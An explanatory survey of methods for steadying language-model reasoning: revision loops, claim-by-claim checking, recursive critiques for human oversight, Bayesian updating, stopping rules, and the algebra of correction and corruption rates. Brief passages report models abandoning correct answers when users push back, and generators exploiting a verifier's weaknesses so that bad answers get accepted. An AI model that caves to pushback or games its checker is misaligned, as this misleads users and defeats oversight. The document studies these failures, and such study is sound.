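# Recursive verification and Bayesian updating as ways to stabilise the reasoning of language models

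## What it means for a model's reasoning to be stable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question, and they can also give the same wrong answer every time. People often propose two remedies together to steady the models' reasoning. Recursive verification means having the model check its answer, revise it and check again. Bayesian updating means treating each check or new fact as evidence and using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to update the probability of a claim. Whether either remedy works depends on the goal, because a procedure can make answers steadier without making them more accurate.

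### How one question gets several answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Raising the temperature, T, flattens the distribution, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one unlikely draw early in the reasoning can change the final answer.

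A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences arose because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

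Variation between runs also affects scores. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times. On one question-answering test, the best method beat a close rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run could easily have ranked them the wrong way round. The spread was about as wide at temperature zero as at 0.7, and longer reasoning did not narrow it. But in a number puzzle called the Game of 24, replacing the rough scoring of partial solutions with a perfect evaluator raised scores and narrowed the spread between runs.

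Rewording the input is another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency among models that grade other models' work when the grading instructions were paraphrased in several ways, although human annotators rated the paraphrases as largely equivalent. Wording made little difference in Ku's *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested GPT-5 on 1,037 law-school admission questions. The model scored 98.8% with a bare prompt, 98.6% with an elaborate expert persona and 98.6% when told to reply in a single letter. Because GPT-5 answered nearly every question correctly, wording had little room to affect its score, so the result may not carry over to harder questions.

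Further conversation can also change a model's answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 to 174. When the follow-up was "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 to 49. Newer models have since replaced all four, but starting accuracy did not predict which models would keep their correct answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found the same with eight rounds of pushback. Eight of their nine reasoning models (models that write out long working before answering) kept to correct answers better than the older GPT-4o did. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest accuracy before the pushback began.

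### Stability, accuracy, calibration and coherence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

*Stability* is how little a model's answer changes under resampling, rewording or further rounds of checking. A model that answers "Sydney" in 100 out of 100 samples, however the user phrases the question, is perfectly stable by this definition.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. On this question the Sydney model scores zero.

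*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. If a model gives each of a hundred geography answers a 70% probability of being right, and 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated, even though 30 are wrong.

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if it follows the rules of probability, whether or not it matches the world. A model that gives Canberra an 80% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 40% is incoherent, because only one city can be the capital and the two figures add up to more than 100%. A model that wrongly favours Sydney can still be coherent, for example if it gives Sydney 99% and all other cities together 1%.

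A model can be stable and coherent while being wrong and badly calibrated, as when it confidently answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Canberra" 60 times in a hundred and "Sydney" 40 times is much less stable but much more useful. Anyone who samples it often enough and takes the most common answer, a technique known as self-consistency, will get the right one, and the variation in its answers is a reason to look the fact up. Resampling the first model doesn't correct its error, and its answers give no sign that it is wrong.

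A model's accuracy can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. When Ku shuffled the order of the options for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its score rose only from 56.7% to 57.5%. But 150 answers changed from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, together nearly a third of the test.

Real models behave like the Sydney model on many questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) pooled runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less, but the model was right slightly more often. The study is weakened by the fact that participants wrote their own prompts and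 nobody logged the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with logged versions and again found more agreement without more accuracy. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition, though never strongly. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a smaller example from a test on legal documents. Two systems each repeated the same label on 28 of 30 items, and five of one system's repeated labels and six of the other's were wrong.

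Written reasoning seems to make a model's errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off and everything else about the model unchanged. In all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two model sizes), reasoning raised the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the smaller model on a mathematics benchmark, this probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting.

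Ku calls the errors of leading models on the law-school test deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically appearing in all five samples. That seems too strong given Ku's own figures. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of the 1,037 questions, and a vote over five samples corrected 18 of those, leaving about ten errors.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

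posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you work in a windowless office and the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain. A colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. You estimate a 90% chance of seeing this if it is raining and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds of rain go from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of about 82%. If the colleague walks past again a minute later with the same umbrella, you learn nothing new about the weather, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your estimate should not change.

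Saadat and Nemzer asked "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, so the question carried no information about which answers were wrong and had a likelihood ratio of 1. A model might still have found a good reason to change its answer by reworking the problem, but the question alone was not a reason to change it. When asked, GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers.

Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief on new evidence, but it does not supply a sensible prior or a sound estimate of the likelihood ratio. A reasoner who gets those wrong can apply the rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion. The rule also implies that a reasoner's later belief should, on average, equal the present one. Researchers can use this implication, called the martingale property, to test for Bayesian behaviour without knowing the right answers.

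### Two proposals and no common method

Recursive verification is meant to fix mistakes that a second look could catch, such as a slip in arithmetic or a contradiction between two paragraphs. It relies on the model sometimes being able to tell good answers from bad ones after it has failed to produce a good one, and experiments on whether models can do this have given mixed results. Bayesian updating is meant to keep the model from changing an answer too much or too little in response to new evidence, such as dropping it because a user sounded doubtful or keeping it after it failed a test.

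Verification and Bayesian updating fit together naturally, since a check produces evidence and Bayes' rule specifies how much that evidence should change a belief. But the phrase "recursive verification and Bayesian updating" does not refer to an established method or a standard algorithm. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and the proposed overall frameworks for stable reasoning vary widely in how much evidence supports them.

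One such proposal is Recursive Cognitive Refinement. In *Would Recursive Self-Verification Reduce Deceptive AI Behaviors?*, the independent researcher Theodore describes it as an internal process in which the model checks its answer and fixes any mistakes. In Theodore's post on the idea on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI safety, the loop runs until the contradictions are gone or time runs out. The post contains no experiment, though Theodore asks readers to suggest a pilot test. Theodore withholds some of the details, partly to protect intellectual property, and concedes that the loop might keep refining an answer without fixing its factual errors. That worry is well founded, because removing contradictions improves coherence but would not correct the Sydney model, which has no contradictions.

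Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, offer a more worked-out scheme, the epistemic control loop. It would sit on top of an existing model and regulate how it generates text. It has four parts:

- an *epistemic state*, a rough classification of whether the model is recalling, inferring or guessing, read from its internal activity
- an *instability signal*, which rises when parallel samples disagree or internal activity drifts
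- *regulated actuation*, which responds to the signal by making sampling less random, triggering a check or spending more computation
- an *epistemic memory* of earlier confident statements, which flags unjustified reversals

This proposal is also conceptual, with no experiments. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the signals "hypothesised regulatory affordances" and say they are not fully validated diagnostics. They add that the term "control loop" implies no guarantee that the process will settle. The April 2026 version lists the technical paper in the series as still under development.

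The instability signal relies on disagreement between samples, so it can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues on semantic entropy, a measure of how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples and 0.46 at detecting errors that were the same every time, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The epistemic memory could make repeated errors more likely by holding a model to an early mistake it had stated with confidence.

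Other researchers have worked on related ideas under other names. In the position paper *LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for a system that monitors, evaluates and regulates its own reasoning strategies. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues treat the correctness of each reasoning step as a hidden variable that depends on the step before. They compute its posterior probability, so that an early error lowers confidence in every step built on it.

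*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) builds and tests a monitoring loop modelled on the Kalman filter, an engineering method that predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate accordingly. The paper defines stability as keeping the mismatches between prediction and measurement within bounds, and states that this does not imply correctness. In 120 runs of a search task, Or secretly misdirected the search tool from the fifth step on, so that it fetched genuine passages about some other question. An agent without the loop adapted to the irrelevant material, so its mismatches shrank and it looked stable while it drifted away from the original question. With the loop, the system detected the drift in 79% of runs but recovered in only 3% of those, or about three runs. Switching off one component raised the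 recovery rate to 19%, so some of the recovery machinery may have interfered with recovery. Without the ability to change how it fetched evidence, the system still detected the drift in 78% of runs but never recovered.

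## The forms that recursive verification takes

People use the phrase "recursive verification" for three different procedures:

- *A revision loop* generates an answer, checks it, revises it and then checks the revision.
- *Claim-by-claim checking* splits an answer into separate claims and checks each of them.
- *Checking the checks* is recursion in the strict sense. One model or person judges the work, and another judges that judgment.

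A small problem can illustrate all three forms. Suppose a user asks a language model how many days after 20 February 2024 is 10 March 2024. The model answers 18, counting eight days to the end of February and ten in March. The right answer is 19, because 2024 was a leap year.

### Loops that generate, check and revise

The simplest loop uses one model for every role. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote three prompts, one each for answering, criticising and revising, and ran them in this order:

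1. The model writes an answer.
2. The model receives the question and its latest answer, and writes feedback.
3. If the feedback contains a stop signal, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the latest answer is final.
4. Otherwise the model receives the question with all its earlier answers and feedback, writes a new answer and returns to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be specific. On the date problem, an example would be "2024 was a leap year, so count 29 days in February." In one of their own examples, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model receives feedback that this is slow, with a suggestion to use the formula N(N + 1)/2, and rewrites the program. Vaguer feedback worked less well. On the task of reversing a text's sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

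But the feedback on the date problem could be that everything looks good, and the loop would then end with the answer 18. This happened often with mathematics. ChatGPT got about a quarter of a set of word problems wrong, yet its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop raised its score by only 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and programming and traced 94% of them to bad feedback and only 6% to a bad revision after good feedback.

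*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a pass or fail. After a fail, the third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the actor tries again with that reflection in its prompt. The system keeps only the last one to three reflections in memory. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

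On the date problem, the evaluator would return "fail", and the reflection might be "I assumed that February had 28 days. Check for a leap year first." In one of the paper's own examples, an agent in a text game had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent took the mug from desk 1, carried it to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. Its reflection noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and the second attempt succeeded.

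The results depend heavily on the source of the evaluator's verdict. For questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answer. This outside feedback keeps the model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, because the loop stops as soon as it reaches a correct answer. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't run this version.

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the loop stopped when the program passed them. On one set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the score fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues also tried the loop without tests on 50 hard problems in Rust, where it scored 52%, against 60% for a single attempt and 68% for the full method. Without tests,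 the agent had no way to detect that a program was already right, so it kept editing and introduced errors.

Mathematicians now use revision loops in research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent, the prover, writes a proof and a verifier reports errors and gaps. The prover keeps its notes between rounds, but each draft goes to a new verifier that sees only the proof and its references, so the prover's reasoning can't influence it. The loop ends when the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps. Running on GPT-5.5, Rethlas proved a result about algebraic groups in 44 minutes. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, had produced a wrong proof of the same result.

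The accepted proof still had a flaw. Rethlas requires proofs to quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem this proof needed was in a copyrighted book. The agent cited a survey article instead, but the theorem in the survey lacked the assertion that the proof relied on. The verifier is supposed to check references, but it accepted this one.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced, has four steps:

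1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer, using the draft and the answers from step 3.

There is no loop. The procedure ends after one pass, whatever the checks find, and keeps no memory for later attempts.

On the date problem, one of the questions might be "How many days did February 2024 have?" A model that overlooked the leap year while counting may still answer this correctly, and can then change 18 to 19. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of a request for politicians born in New York. The model's draft listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, but when asked separately where each was born, the model answered Chicago and Boston, and it left both out of the final list. In tests with Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, only about 17% of the names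 in such lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, so it often had the knowledge to catch its own mistakes.

A model checks its draft better if it can't see the draft while answering the verification questions, because models tend to repeat text that is in front of them. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of this check. When the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view, 29% of the names on its final lists were right, compared with 36% when it answered the questions in a new prompt without the draft. It also helps to ask "How many days did February 2024 have?" rather than "Did February 2024 have 28 days?", because models tended to agree with the fact in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

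These gains came partly from shorter lists, which lost correct names as well as wrong ones. In the 36% version, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises Chain-of-Verification for relying on the model's own knowledge, which means it may endorse errors. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that February 2024 had 28 days will confirm its wrong answer however the question is phrased. Another weakness is that true claims can still lead to a wrong answer. A model could correctly count nine remaining days in February and ten in March, then add them to get 18.

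Checkers of mathematical proofs therefore examine the steps between claims as well as the claims. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that checking each step caught subtle errors that graders of whole proofs missed. But the checker failed to confirm three valid proofs because the underlying model lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists leave unstated.

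### Repeating a check and checking a check

Verification is recursive when a model checks a previous check, for example when it is asked whether the criticism "this answer overlooks the leap year" is correct. Asking a model five times whether 18 is right only repeats the same check.

*VeriMath* (2026), a system that writes mathematics questions for schools, requires each question to pass verification several times in a row. If a question fails, the system repairs it, up to three times. Repeating the check makes a bad question less likely to pass by chance, but it won't catch an error the verifier makes every time, such as ignoring leap years.

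The idea of checking checks is older than language models. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge directly. The proposal extends the familiar premise that judging work is often easier than producing it. Judging a critique may likewise be easier than writing one, because the critique has already picked out the steps that matter. If this holds at every level, people could supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging critiques of critiques.

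In their procedure, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question, then writes a critique and its own answer. A second-level critic reads both answers and two such critiques, and again gives its own answer. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. On the date problem, the two answers might be 18 and 19. One first-level critic might defend 18 because "February has 28 days", while another points out the leap year. The second-level critic then only has to check whether the year is a leap year.

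A second-level critique requires four earlier pieces of work, so it takes about as much effort as five first attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took roughly equal effort. In the first experiment, 32 people with university degrees worked on five sets of 64 exam questions. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for second-level critiques, and it rose at each level in the other four subjects too. Second-level critiques also beat a vote among five first answers in every subject.

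The advantage nearly disappears when second-level critiques are compared with a vote among first-level critiques, which is the comparison that shows whether the second level adds anything. Second-level critiques were four percentage points better in mathematics and 2.6 points better on visual puzzles. In the other three subjects the difference was between zero and one point, which is less than one question out of 64. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the first level. The team tried a third level in two subjects, where it was better than votes among second-level critiques by about three points in one and four in the other.

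In the next experiment, which was closer to the intended use, people judged answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. In ten of twelve comparisons, the people were more accurate than the model output they were judging, which is encouraging for human oversight. But third-level judgments were less accurate than second-level ones in three of the four settings, by about 1.5 to 5 points. These differences are small and could be noise, but they don't support the idea that judging gets easier at each level.

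Models did worse when they filled every role themselves. In most cases, their critiques at any level did not reliably improve on their first answers. Results for Qwen2.5 14B suggest why. Its first-level critic was right 98% of the time when both answers it reviewed were right, 56% when only one was right, and 1% when both were wrong. The critic mostly accepted whatever the two answers agreed on. Higher levels built on such critiques could make the final answer more stable, but they would rarely correct a mistake that the model makes every time. These are small models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

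There is also a general reason to doubt that the premise holds at every level. A critique is easy to judge when it makes a specific claim, such as "2024 was a leap year". Judging "I found no errors" requires going through the whole work again. Even a short, specific critique can be hard to judge if it depends on knowledge that the person judging it lacks. In that case, another level of critique adds text without making the judgment easier.

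### Checking proposed errors

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a newer system that applies the premise only to specific criticisms, where it is most plausible. Its proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. Its validator classifies each one separately as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if the validator confirms at least one substantial error. On the date problem, the proposer might object that the model overlooked the leap year and that it should have counted 20 February itself. The validator should confirm the first objection and dismiss the second.

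When gpt-oss-120b filled both roles, it was better at judging a proposed error than a whole solution. It scored 0.90 at telling substantial errors from spurious ones and 0.68 at telling wrong solutions from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. The 0.90 score covers only errors the proposer had found.

Nie and colleagues also compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 repeated judgments of the whole solution. They set both methods to reject no more than 5% of correct solutions. On competition problems, voting rejected 38% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 70%. On research-level problems, the figures were 36% and 58%. Adding votes helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

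OSVerify breaks a solution into parts and also checks the proposed errors. Liu, who worked on the system, reports a test that separates the two. The team added the validator to existing verifiers and required that no correct solution be rejected. With the validator, a debate between models caught 81% of wrong solutions, up from 71%. This is good evidence that checking the errors a verifier proposes can help, though the test set had only 37 correct solutions.

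The validator can dismiss false alarms, which lets the proposer be more suspicious, but it can't find an error that the proposer missed. If the proposer doesn't raise the leap year, the answer 18 passes. In Liu's most striking case, twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of a conjecture in number theory. OSVerify, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error. The proposer must have found it, so the result is probably due more to the close reading of small parts than to the second level of checking. DeepSeek had earlier divided the work in a similar way when training its mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2, with one model checking the errors that another reported.

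### When to stop

Every loop needs a stopping rule, and the usual one is to stop when the checker accepts an answer. Under this rule, each retry is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer, and one such mistake ends the loop. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, and a model that can't solve the problem submits up to 20 of them. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the checker accepts one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

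Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, point out that a generator that adapts to a verifier's feedback can end up exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on isolated answers may then accept more and more bad ones. The paper proposes a statistical stopping rule that limits the expected share of false acceptances, but the rule requires past runs with known outcomes.

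False acceptances do more damage when later work builds on them. In Danus, another system that Liu describes, a team of agents adds proved facts to a shared collection once a verifier accepts them. In one five-day run the collection grew to 3,157 facts, of which the final proof needed 499. Liu reports that the verifier occasionally accepts false facts. The system can withdraw a fact and everything that depends on it, but only after someone or something notices the error.

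One response is to treat the verifier's approval as provisional. *Bolzano* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, uses a language model as its verifier and treats accepted proofs as candidates until a person or a formal proof checker has examined them. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) includes such an examination in its procedure. The prover and verifier work in a loop until the verifier accepts a proof or a fixed number of rounds has passed. The prover then translates an accepted proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a person confirms that the Lean version states the original theorem.

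In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) look for a stopping rule that needs no verdict. They argue that a fixed number of steps is too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones, that a token limit measures the amount of computation and not the value of more reasoning, and that a model's stated confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions.

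Their proposal starts by giving the system an explicit record of its reasoning. The record lists claims, partial answers and open questions, marks which claims support or contradict each other, and attaches a confidence to each item. Two operations change it. *Expansion*, P, adds a new piece of evidence, and *consolidation*, Q, resolves contradictions and merges duplicates without adding anything. The *order-gap* measures how much it matters which comes first:

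Ω = ‖Q(P(θ)) − P(Q(θ))‖

Here θ is the current record, and the bars denote the distance between the two results. If the order makes a large difference, new evidence is still changing the record. The system stops when the average distance over the last few steps falls below a threshold.

Guha and colleagues illustrate the rule with a record of two numbers, confidence c and remaining uncertainty u. Evidence of relevance α raises c by α(1 − c), and consolidation multiplies u by 0.9(1 − c). The order-gap is then 0.9 × α × (1 − c) × u. They start with c = 0.2 and u = 0.8, average the gap over two steps and set the threshold at 0.025.

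| Step | Relevance of evidence | Confidence afterwards | Order-gap | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.029 | – |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.506 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.704 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.718 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

The system stops after step 4. A fifth piece of evidence, also of relevance 0.05, would have raised its confidence only to 0.732, so it lost little by stopping.

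This is a worked example, and the paper reports no test on a real system. Guha and colleagues say that a small gap does not guarantee a right answer. The gap also stays small if the relevant evidence never arrives. By their equations, if the evidence at step 2 had been as irrelevant as at step 1, the gap there would have been 0.019 and the average 0.024, just under the threshold. The system would have stopped after two steps with a confidence of 0.278, before reaching the useful evidence at step 3.

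## The arithmetic of repeated revision

The correction rate, c, is the share of a model's initially wrong answers that a round of revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of its initially right answers that the round makes wrong. Given these two rates and the starting accuracy, we can use simple algebra to work out whether another round will raise the model's accuracy and where that accuracy will settle if the rounds continue.

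### One round

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It then revises every answer, with a correction rate of 40% and a corruption rate of 5%. It corrects 160 of the 400 wrong answers and corrupts 30 of the 600 right ones, so it now has 730 right answers and its accuracy has risen from 60% to 73%.

If p₀ is accuracy before the revision and p₁ is accuracy afterwards, then

p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c

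The first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that start wrong and that the model repairs. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of answers scored by the same standard before and after revision. For example, *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports a test of Self-Refine, the loop of feedback and revision by Madaan and colleagues, on 680 answers from four models. Initially, 287 answers were right and 393 were wrong. The loop repaired 17.3% of the wrong answers and damaged 4.5% of the right ones. The equation gives 0.422 × 0.955 + 0.578 × 0.173 = 0.503, which matches the reported final accuracy of 50.3%.

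If the model in the first example had started with 950 right answers instead of 600, the same two rates would lower its accuracy from 95% to 92.25%, because it would spoil about 48 right answers and repair only 20 of the 50 wrong ones. The model revises as well as before, but it has far fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

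### The break-even condition

Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more answers than it corrupts, that is, when (1 − p₀)c is greater than p₀γ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p₀ gives

c > γ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The multiplier on the right is the odds that an initial answer is correct. It is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and corrupts 5% of its correct answers would have to correct more than 95% of its wrong ones to improve its accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at this starting accuracy no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above one in 19, or about 5.3%, because a model can't correct more than 100% of its errors.

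The condition is probably harder to meet in practice than this suggests, because strong models may also correct a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one only 16.7%. Li's explanation is that the stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. At a correction rate of 16.7%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy becomes less accurate if it corrupts more than about 0.9% of its right answers.

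Solving the same inequality for p₀ gives the starting accuracy below which revision helps:

p₀ < c / (c + γ)

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With Chain-of-Verification, the claim-by-claim method, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and corrupted 7.5% of its right ones. With RARR, which looks up evidence, it corrected 47.1% and corrupted 4.5%. The break-even accuracies are therefore 84% and 91%. These figures are only a rough guide to other tasks, since the correction rate for Chain-of-Verification ranged from 32% to 52% across the three sets.

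If a model never corrupts a right answer, revision can't lower its accuracy, though it still takes time and money. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 corrupted no right answers when it tried the questions again, and that its accuracy rose significantly. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning corrupted 30% of its right answers and gained only 2.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash neither corrected nor corrupted any answers. The test had only 35 items, so an observed corruption rate of zero doesn't rule out a true rate of several per cent.

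### Many rounds

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, the one-round equation can be applied again and again. Writing pₜ for accuracy after t rounds and collecting terms gives

pₜ = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ₋₁

Accuracy stops changing when pₜ equals pₜ₋₁. Calling that value p\* and solving for it gives p\* = c / (c + γ), the same number as the break-even accuracy. Subtracting p\* from both sides then shows how the distance to it changes:

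pₜ − p\* = (1 − c − γ)(pₜ₋₁ − p\*)

Every round multiplies the distance by the same factor, so after t rounds

pₜ = p\* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p\*)

With c = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.40 / 0.45, or 88.9%, and each round leaves 55% of the remaining distance. Accuracy approaches the limit from either side, so repeated revision makes a model that starts above it less accurate.

| Round | Start at 60% | Start at 95% |
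|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 89.2% |

A model's starting accuracy affects its accuracy along the way but not the value it eventually approaches. After ten rounds of revision, these two models would be almost equally accurate, although one began 35 points ahead.

Individual answers keep changing after accuracy levels off. At the limit, 88.9% of answers are right and 11.1% are wrong. In each further round, the model corrupts 5% of the right answers and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. Each of these changes affects 4.4% of all answers, so accuracy stays constant while 8.9% of answers switch between right and wrong. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the answers have settled, and a user with a single question would get a right or wrong answer depending on the round in which the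 loop stopped.

The loop can also be very slow. If a model corrects a wrong solution to a hard problem 4% of the time and corrupts a right one 3% of the time, its chance of being right approaches a limit of only 57%, and it takes about ten rounds to halve the distance to that limit. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* that a model which improves its solutions slightly more often than it degrades them will end up right more than half the time, so a majority vote among many long runs should be right even if each check is unreliable. They tested this with a small DeepSeek model on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. A vote among 128 ordinary attempts had failed on nine of the problems, and votes among long revision runs solved five of those nine. One of the five took 80 rounds and about ten million tokens.

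The abstract of *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* describes convergence to a correct solution as guaranteed under this condition, but that claim is too strong for a single run. At a limit of 57%, each run keeps switching between right and wrong answers, and the vote makes the result stable. Liu and colleagues also found that the vote could succeed when corruption was more frequent than correction, because the right solutions all agreed and the wrong ones were scattered. That advantage would shrink for a model whose wrong answers tend to match, a pattern Althoubi found when Qwen3 models reasoned at length.

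### Predicting five rounds from one

If the many-round formula is right, one round of revision should be enough to forecast all later rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They measured the starting accuracy and the two rates in a single round, then compared the predicted curve with the results of five real rounds. They sampled five responses to each question to reduce noise.

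Yang and colleagues compared the predicted and measured curves by plotting them together, and the curves were close. Because of the cost, they ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, including all eight datasets with one model and all eight models on one set of yes-or-no questions. The models are now old, but the formula applies to any model whose rates stay constant, however capable it is.

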